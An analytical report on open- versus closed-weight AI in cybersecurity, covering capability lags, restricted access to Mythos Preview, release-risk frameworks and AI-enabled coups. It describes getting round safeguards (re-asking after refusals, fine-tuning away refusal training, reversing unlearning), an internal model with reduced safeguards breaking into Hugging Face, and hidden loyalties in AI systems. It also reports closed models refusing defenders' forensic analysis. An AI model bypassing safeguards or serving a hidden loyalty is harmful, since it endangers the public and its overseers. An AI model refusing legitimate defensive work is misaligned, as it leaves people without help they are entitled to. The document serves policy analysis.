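What a lag is worth depends on how fast the leader improves. Mozilla's conversion of a 4.4-month lag into tasks 1.74 times as long has a general form. If the leader's ability doubles every T months, a lag of L months puts the leader ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

For a lag of four months, the formula gives:

| Ability doubles every | Calculation | Leader is ahead by |
|---|---|---|
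| 7 months | 2^(4/7) | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2^(4/4) | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2^(4/1) | 16 times |

Ability here means the time horizon.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends and solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests can no longer give a reliable time horizon. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the leader's time horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind and that the doubling time since 2024 was also 5.7 months, which makes the leader's time horizon about twice as long.

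A follower can make up for a lead of that size by spending more. In the same study, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, that task length rose 3.4-fold to 10.5 hours. Open models also make each attempt cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on its range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

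Repetition helps too. If K3 really succeeds one time in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.9^n

or 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. A closed model that succeeds seven times in ten needs only three attempts to reach 97%. Against a network where nobody is watching, the attacker with K3 mainly loses time. Against one with working alarms, 22 attempts would probably give the attacker away, and the closed model's advantage is much larger. More attempts are also of little use for a step that the model cannot do at all, as K3 apparently could not when it had to run its own code in Chrome.

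The same lag matters more when progress speeds up, because halving T squares the leader's advantage. The leading laboratories increasingly use their own models for AI research, and this could happen to the leader before anyone else. Suppose a follower is four months behind, ability doubles every four months, and the leader then starts to improve twice as fast while the follower carries on as before. After six months the leader has made twelve months' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower six. The distance between them has grown from four to ten months of progress at the old rate, so the leader's advantage has grown from 2 times to

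2^(10/4) = 5.7 times

The measured lag, however, has grown by only one month. The follower has reached the level that the leader passed one month into the period, so it is now five months behind. Tracking only the lag would miss that the leader's advantage nearly tripled.

Followers can also use AI to speed up their research, but those using open models have weaker assistants than the leader does. Distillation would pass some of the leader's gains on to them, but only after some weeks, and a lead of a few weeks matters more when ability doubles every month.

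### Cheaper training and the leader's advantage

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, but this doesn't guarantee that followers catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why by separating two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a model of a given quality. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, so the company with the most money also moves ahead while everyone else reaches its old position.

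A simple version of their argument gives the size of the lag. Suppose the quality of a model depends on the money spent on training multiplied by efficiency, which doubles every D months. A company that spends 1/k as much as the leader then reaches any given quality later by

D × log2(k)

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and that the computing power needed for image classification halves every nine months. Together, these trends double efficiency about every 6.5 months. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 22 months behind and would stay that far behind as long as both budgets remained constant.

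Open developers are much closer than that. They may spend more than a tenth of what the leaders spend, and they also benefit from distillation and published research, whereas Pilz and colleagues assume that each company can use only the models it trains. That assumption also fails for users of open weights, since people who could never have trained a model can use a published one. Publication therefore greatly strengthens the access effect, but it doesn't cancel the performance effect, because the company with the most chips can turn any published method into a better model.

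How much the remaining lead is worth depends on the task. Computers could identify handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model adds little. When a task has such a ceiling, the leader stops gaining and followers catch up. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects what it calls "meek" models to approach the best ones more generally, because each additional dollar spent on training improves a model by less.

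The lead is worth more when a new ability appears suddenly once spending reaches a certain level. Pilz and colleagues write that the largest investors may enjoy "reduced competition or even a full monopoly" until others reach that level. The lead is also worth more when people compete directly. A share-trading program that is a fraction of a second faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, although it is hardly better in absolute terms.

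The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He argued that whether the first project to build a machine of superhuman intelligence would gain such a lead depends on how long the rise from roughly human ability takes. If it takes decades, rivals a few months behind will go through it at almost the same time. If it takes days or weeks, one project may finish before the next has started. T in the formula would then be so short that a lag of four months would be enormous.

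A long lead is not enough for dominance by itself. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not come to dominate the world. The cyber measurements are also far from Bostrom's scenario, since they put the leader perhaps two or three times ahead of models that anyone can download. His argument still matters because the same lag could become intolerable within months if AI research sped up, and measuring the lag would give little warning.

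### Repairs and contests

When a defender repairs a known flaw, a model that writes a correct repair is as useful as a better one, because the flaw is either repaired or not. A better model does help in searching for unknown flaws. Suppose an open model can find 60 flaws in a program, and the best closed model can find those 60 and 20 more. A company that searches with the open model and repairs everything it finds is safe from attackers who use the same model. But an attacker with the closed model can still find 20 flaws, and needs only one. Even if the open model improved until it could find 79 of the 80, that attacker would still have a flaw to use.

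The example shows why a model that is close behind is worth so little against the holder of the best one. It exaggerates in one respect, because a defender with the weaker model will sometimes find flaws that the stronger one misses. Most break-ins also do not need an unknown flaw. Attackers often use stolen passwords or known flaws that the victim has neglected to fix, and open models are good enough for much of the defence against these.

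The best evidence that AI can give defenders the upper hand comes from a closed model. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026 after getting early access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), writing for Epoch AI, find the wider evidence less clear. They estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, but could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws in real software, because the companies that tried it also spent far more on searching.

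The clearest case of an open model helping a defender is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the break-in of July 2026. The company's staff had to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. They first sent the records to closed models, which refused to analyse them because they contained real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on their own machines avoided the refusals and kept the evidence inside the company. The model did the job despite being months behind the best closed models, and its advantage was that no provider could refuse the work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that nobody ran a matched comparison, so the incident cannot show how much the choice of model contributed.

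Attackers benefit from the same freedom. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions. Forum talk is weak evidence of actual attacks, but the testers also found restrictions easy to get past. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks.

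Epoch AI's experiment from October 2026 is stronger evidence. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that need only one click by the victim, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's code is public, so a fix appears there before the update reaches users. Anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack users who are still waiting for the update. Closed models can do this too. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret.

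Given these results, repairing known flaws is less safe than it looks. Publishing a fix lets attackers study it and target users who haven't installed it yet. The attacker's model only has to be good enough to understand the fix, so GLM-5.3 being half a year behind makes little difference. Defenders stay ahead by delivering updates faster, and most of the delay in delivery has nothing to do with model quality.

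Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system which stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is right that defenders can share what works, but each still has to install it, while a gang can start using a new model without anyone's approval. The evidence so far suggests that open models help skilled defenders, such as Hugging Face's staff, and help attackers mainly against organisations that are slow to update. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

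### The time between having a model and using it

A lag could help defenders if they use it to prepare. Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its spread to almost everyone. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this buffer well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, since controlling its spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

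Getting a model is only the start of that work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the jump in repairs partly to better models and partly to what its engineers learned about directing them and filtering out false alarms. A company that downloads K3 also needs the recommended 64 accelerators or a hosting provider, and people who can check the results. It then has to write, test and install the repairs.

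Commey calculates the chance that a group of defenders with early access finishes this work in time. They have to be done before the model becomes public and before sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent in some other way, such as theft or a foreign release. The chance is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the head start in years, 1/μ is the average time defenders need, and 1/λ is the average time attackers need. In Commey's illustrative baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so the defenders take about five months on average and the attackers about thirteen. The table compares these defenders with a slower group that needs two years, as a hospital with old equipment might.

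| Head start | Defenders who need about 5 months | Defenders who need 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| no public release | 72% | 34% |

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at cyber attacks. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On these assumptions, a two-week head start is long enough to test a model but far too short for most organisations to protect themselves. Six months, roughly the measured cyber lag, would help a well-staffed company like Mozilla much more than a hospital.

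Keeping the model closed permanently raises the slower group's chance only to 34%, because the attackers usually find a substitute first. Commey concludes from this that, in general, withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get an equivalent. If well-funded attackers find substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders, keeping weights closed can hold back the defenders more. But it does hold back amateur criminals, who have few substitutes and gain almost the full benefit when a developer publishes the weights.

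The head start is also limited to defenders the developer chooses. Mozilla could use Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access. A company without access could have spent the same six months waiting for an open model that could do the same work, and would have started its repairs on the day attackers got that model.

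## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: capabilities that stay closed

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each decided who could use their models' strongest cyber abilities, and both ran other models that no outsider could use. An open-weight model of the same strength would end that exclusivity, but it would give criminals the same abilities, and nobody could withdraw it once it was released. This is the hardest case for the argument that open models can check a monopoly, because the abilities with which a monopoly could do the most damage are the ones open developers have the most reason not to release.

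### How Anthropic and OpenAI rationed access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon's cloud offered the model only to customers on an allow-list, which gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

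On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and health care. The new members had to meet security requirements. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, lists India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and several European countries, as well as NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

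Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by reach makes sense for defence, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix also reaches hospitals that could never have joined. By Anthropic's count, the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June. But a private company chose the partners, and the countries named in the press were American allies and partners.

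OpenAI restricted what GPT-6 Astra would do for ordinary customers rather than withholding the model from them. On 1 September it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to loosen those limits for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

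Checking accounts and filtering requests both depend on the developer running the model, so neither can work for published weights.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) quotes Anthropic's expectation that many companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI, another closed developer, took less time. Its GPT-5.5 equalled the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network that same month, while open models were still behind in July. So far, competition among American laboratories has ended one company's exclusive hold on a capability sooner than open models have, though it leaves these capabilities under one government.

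### Results from models that nobody else has

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with high-dimensional geometric problems that researchers believe even quantum computers cannot solve. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, attributes the results to an internal research version of Claude. One paper describes a faster way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards. The other three support the security of lattice methods.

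The attack is faster only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of academic cryptographers, calculated that the attack would take more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest version of the standards, far more than any conceivable computer could perform. Humans still need to check the proofs. Anthropic also wrote them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematical arguments, but only AI models have compared the Lean statements with the papers.

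Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government and some independent cryptographers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that other researchers heard of the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. Rumours then spread for two weeks, including false claims that RSA, a much older and more common method, had been broken. ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the papers, calling the work "deeply remarkable". The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle".

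The discovery was harmless, but the public had no influence on the outcome. ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older method. For two weeks, only a company, a government and a few academics knew whether the standard was safe.

Earlier in the year Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing the attack. Open models can do some work of this kind. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks that compares four closed models with the open GLM-5.2. Each model broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical weaknesses. Each also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which nobody knew a practical attack, so GLM-5.2 broke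 at least six of those.

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that the manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without formal proofs. Outside mathematicians can check and use a published theorem, but they cannot put their own questions to the model. OpenAI also chooses what to publish, and it has more reason to publish a theorem, which brings it prestige, than a cheaper way to train models, which would be worth more as a secret.

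Unreleased models can also harm outsiders. Commey recounts that OpenAI traced the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to IM1, an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

### Why open developers may stop at this level

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open release. The framework, dated November 2026, is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

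Suppose there is a 5% chance that users will find a dangerous ability in a new model, which would then cause $100 million of damage a month for 18 months, until defences catch up. The developer of a closed model could switch the ability off. For an open model, the expected damage is

0.05 × 18 × $100 million = $90 million

In the earlier example, publishing the weights cost the company $250 million and brought in $300 million. The company loses $40 million by publishing if it has to pay for the damage, but gains $50 million if the victims bear that cost. Tse and colleagues note that the law has not settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm, so a cautious developer and a reckless one may reach opposite decisions about the same model.

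Safeguards do little to reduce the risk once the weights are public. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a few harmful examples is enough to undo that training, and an attacker can get the model to write the examples. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed the best of these methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A separate program that screens requests is even easier to defeat, because whoever runs the model can leave it out.

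According to Tse and colleagues, removing dangerous material from the data before training works better, since a user cannot reactivate a skill the model never learned. This approach is more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. A user can also supply the missing information later, for instance through a search tool.

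Governments would probably press a developer hard not to release the weights of a model as strong as Mythos. Washington intervened over Fable 5 when only paid access was available, and China's draft export rules might prohibit the release of a model that strong. The developer would also give up more profit than it would by releasing a weaker model.

### Testing a model before publishing it

OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and his colleagues at the company trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, using biological tasks with access to web search and hacking challenges in a programming environment. They then compared the result with other open and closed models.

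The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, it may have slightly exceeded the open models already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the altered gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on one test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI judged the added risk small enough to publish gpt-oss.

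This is a sensible way to test a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and a test of laboratory knowledge cannot show whether someone could make a weapon. The reasoning also relied on similar open models already being available, so it would not justify releasing the first open model to match Mythos Preview. Once someone had published that model, every later developer could use the comparison to justify its own release.

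Tse and colleagues propose a general procedure that sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model with ordinary precautions. They should release a yellow one in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. A model's zone depends on what a skilled attacker could get it to do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how much harm society can absorb. An open model should reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it.

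The framework also requires more testing the closer an open model comes to the closed frontier, and the most for a model that exceeds it. Models well behind need only light checks. The rule makes sense as a precaution, but it puts the heaviest burden on the models that could do most to prevent a monopoly. That burden grows when closed developers restrict access to a capability, because an open model adds much more risk if it gives criminals an ability they cannot buy anywhere than if it duplicates a product already on sale.

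The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and supported by some 30 countries, reaches a less firm conclusion. According to a summary by Tse and colleagues, it says the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, but methods for making safeguards hard to remove are not yet reliable. It also warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. For example, ten releases that each add a 1% chance of a disaster create a combined chance of almost 10%.

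### Whom withholding delays

Commey models when keeping weights closed reduces harm. A laboratory has a finished AI model that could help both attackers and defenders, and a planner chooses how to release it. Three groups respond. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign one. Defenders are spread over many companies and volunteer projects. Opportunists attack only if a capable model is cheap and easy to get.

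The planner wants to maximise

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

b is the model's yearly benefit to people and H is the yearly harm. The factor e^(−ρt) gives later years less weight, and I is a single term for irreversible losses. Harm rises when adversaries gain more ability than defenders, and rises faster as that gap widens. Misuse by opportunists also adds to the harm.

If a group finds a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, its chance of still lacking one after t years is

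e^(−λt)

Publication would give a group a share of the model's full usefulness equal to the chance that the group has not yet found a substitute. In Commey's baseline, λ, the yearly rate of finding one, is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Publication after one year would give the adversaries 39% of the full gain and the defenders 50%, because the adversaries are more likely to have found a substitute by then. Opportunists would gain nearly 100%.

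Withholding therefore helps most when opportunists do much of the damage, or when defenders find substitutes faster than serious attackers. In one of Commey's examples, λ is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, so publication after a year would give adversaries 82% of the full gain and defenders only 22%. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding does not hinder that state and only deprives defenders.

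Even in that last case publication is not always better. With Commey's baseline values, publishing a model with safeguards adds 0.26 a year in benefits to ordinary users and 0.21 in misuse by opportunists. Spread over time, the cost of not being able to recall the model is 0.13 a year. Publication is worthwhile only if it also saves defenders at least

0.21 + 0.13 − 0.26 = 0.08

a year in harm. These values are invented and have no natural unit, but they indicate what someone would need to measure.

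Commey compared four release policies, first with the baseline values and then with 2,048 other combinations.

| Policy | Score with baseline values | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Access only through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions, at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

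The best baseline policy gives selected defenders 1.72 years alone with the model. Commey warns against reading that as advice, because the calculation allowed two years at most. Access only through the developer was best in 7.7% of combinations when the range of values tried was narrower and in 32.3% when it was wider. It was also best more often when opportunists did more damage, rising from 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2% in the highest. Nobody has measured where real misuse falls in that range.

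Cheap drones helped Ukraine fight a larger and better-equipped army, but the advantage shrank once both sides had them, and cheap attacks forced both to pay for expensive defences. Commey limits the comparison with AI weights to how a capability spreads. A country has to build and supply each drone, whereas anyone can copy weights at almost no cost.

The baseline assigns no cost to abuse by the model's owner, or by a government that takes control of the owner, so it leaves out the main danger of a frontier monopoly. Commey varied the one-off cost of a failure in a closed system, which can include such a takeover. Access only through the developer was the best option in 25.8% of combinations in the lowest quarter of that cost's range, but in only 12.7% in the highest quarter.

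### The dilemma

An open model can end a leader's exclusive use of dangerous abilities only by making them available to everyone, including people who would misuse them. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have already reduced the hacking skills of recent models. That makes their models safer to publish but less useful to a company that needs to find its own security flaws before someone with Mythos Preview does.

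The dilemma concerns only abilities that are dangerous if anyone can use them and that also give their owner power over others. Breaking into networks is the clearest current example, and designing weapons could become another.

Restraint is also hard to maintain. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If six developers could each produce a Mythos-class open model, and each had a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all of them would do so is

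0.9^6 = 53%

The most permissive developer would in effect decide for everyone. That makes a lasting monopoly less likely, but the public may also get the ability without any of the preparation that a planned release allows.

### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes the most serious danger of leaving such abilities solely with their owners. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom refuse. AI systems that can do these people's work would remove that obstacle.

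They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others, such as an army, later adopt. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. The group might be the leaders of a company, or the head of a government that controls one.

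Open models would help mainly against a group with exclusive access to a powerful model. A public model of similar ability would let opponents detect and resist some of what the group did, but the group would probably have more computing power and could run many more copies. Open weights would help less against leaders who already command an army. Open weights could also help researchers look for hidden loyalties in a model, since inspecting its weights reveals more than questioning it, but no known test reliably finds such loyalties.

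The argument is a forecast, and the evidence from 2026 supports only parts of it. Companies keep some models to themselves, and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. But nobody has used an exclusive model to seize power, and the leads in 2026 were short. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations within two months. The danger would grow if AI sped up AI research and one project moved far ahead before outsiders knew.

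### Four ways out

Developers could delay open release and give defenders the model first. Commey suggests tying the release to milestones, such as tested repairs and help for organisations that cannot make their own repairs, instead of a fixed date. That works best for flaws that someone can repair, and helps less against an ability such as mass persuasion, which cannot be patched.

The delay also prolongs the leader's advantage. If an open developer six months behind waits another six, the leader is a year ahead, and on the cyber trend of early 2026 its advantage grows from about 2.4 times to 5.9 times. A delay set by the closed leader would be worse, because the leader would profit from every extra month. The decision would have to rest with a body that doesn't profit from the delay, and no such body exists.

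Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's main remedy for exclusive access is to share access with several states or vetted bodies, along with rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup. Glasswing is the nearest existing example of shared access. Its members can find flaws in their own software without relying on Anthropic's staff, but the model still runs on machines that Anthropic or its licensed hosts control. Anthropic can end the arrangement, and the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the US government can too.

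A stronger version would give each body its own copy of the weights. Commey suggests something similar for emergencies: an approved model that an infrastructure operator runs on its own machines without publishing it. No supplier could then withdraw it. But every additional holder is another place from which the weights can leak. If each holder has a 0.5% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one is

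1 − 0.995^n

which comes to 2.5% for five holders and 63% for 200. The number of holders would have to be large enough that they would not all act together, yet small enough to keep the weights secure. Five rival governments would do better on both counts than 200 companies in allied countries. But the United States would have to agree to arm a rival, and the people those governments rule would gain nothing from an arrangement among their rulers.

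Outside auditors working inside the laboratories could find out how strong the unreleased models are and what each company does with them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Tse and colleagues, writing about open models, argue that a proper audit needs full access to a model's weights and internal workings, since ordinary tests show only the minimum it can do.

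Auditors would reveal a secret lead, giving governments and competitors time to respond, but they cannot give anyone else the same capability. METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but only about six weeks afterwards. The cryptographers who saw Anthropic's drafts could assess the danger, but they did not stop the rumours. Auditors invited by a laboratory can also lose their access, and they would have little hope of restraining a government that had taken over the laboratory.

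Stronger public defences would protect people no matter who holds the best model. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that receives reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the government has published no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws is becoming more of a bottleneck than finding them, so defenders may gain more from money and staff than from a stronger model.

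The response to the lattice papers is an example of defence that does not require access to a secret model. The review group advised organisations to combine encryption schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery cannot break them all, and to design systems that can replace a scheme quickly. Tse and colleagues give the example of DNA synthesis companies screening orders for dangerous sequences. Such measures also ease the dilemma, because a society that can withstand more misuse can tolerate stronger open models. They do not protect against a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research, because there is no flaw to repair.
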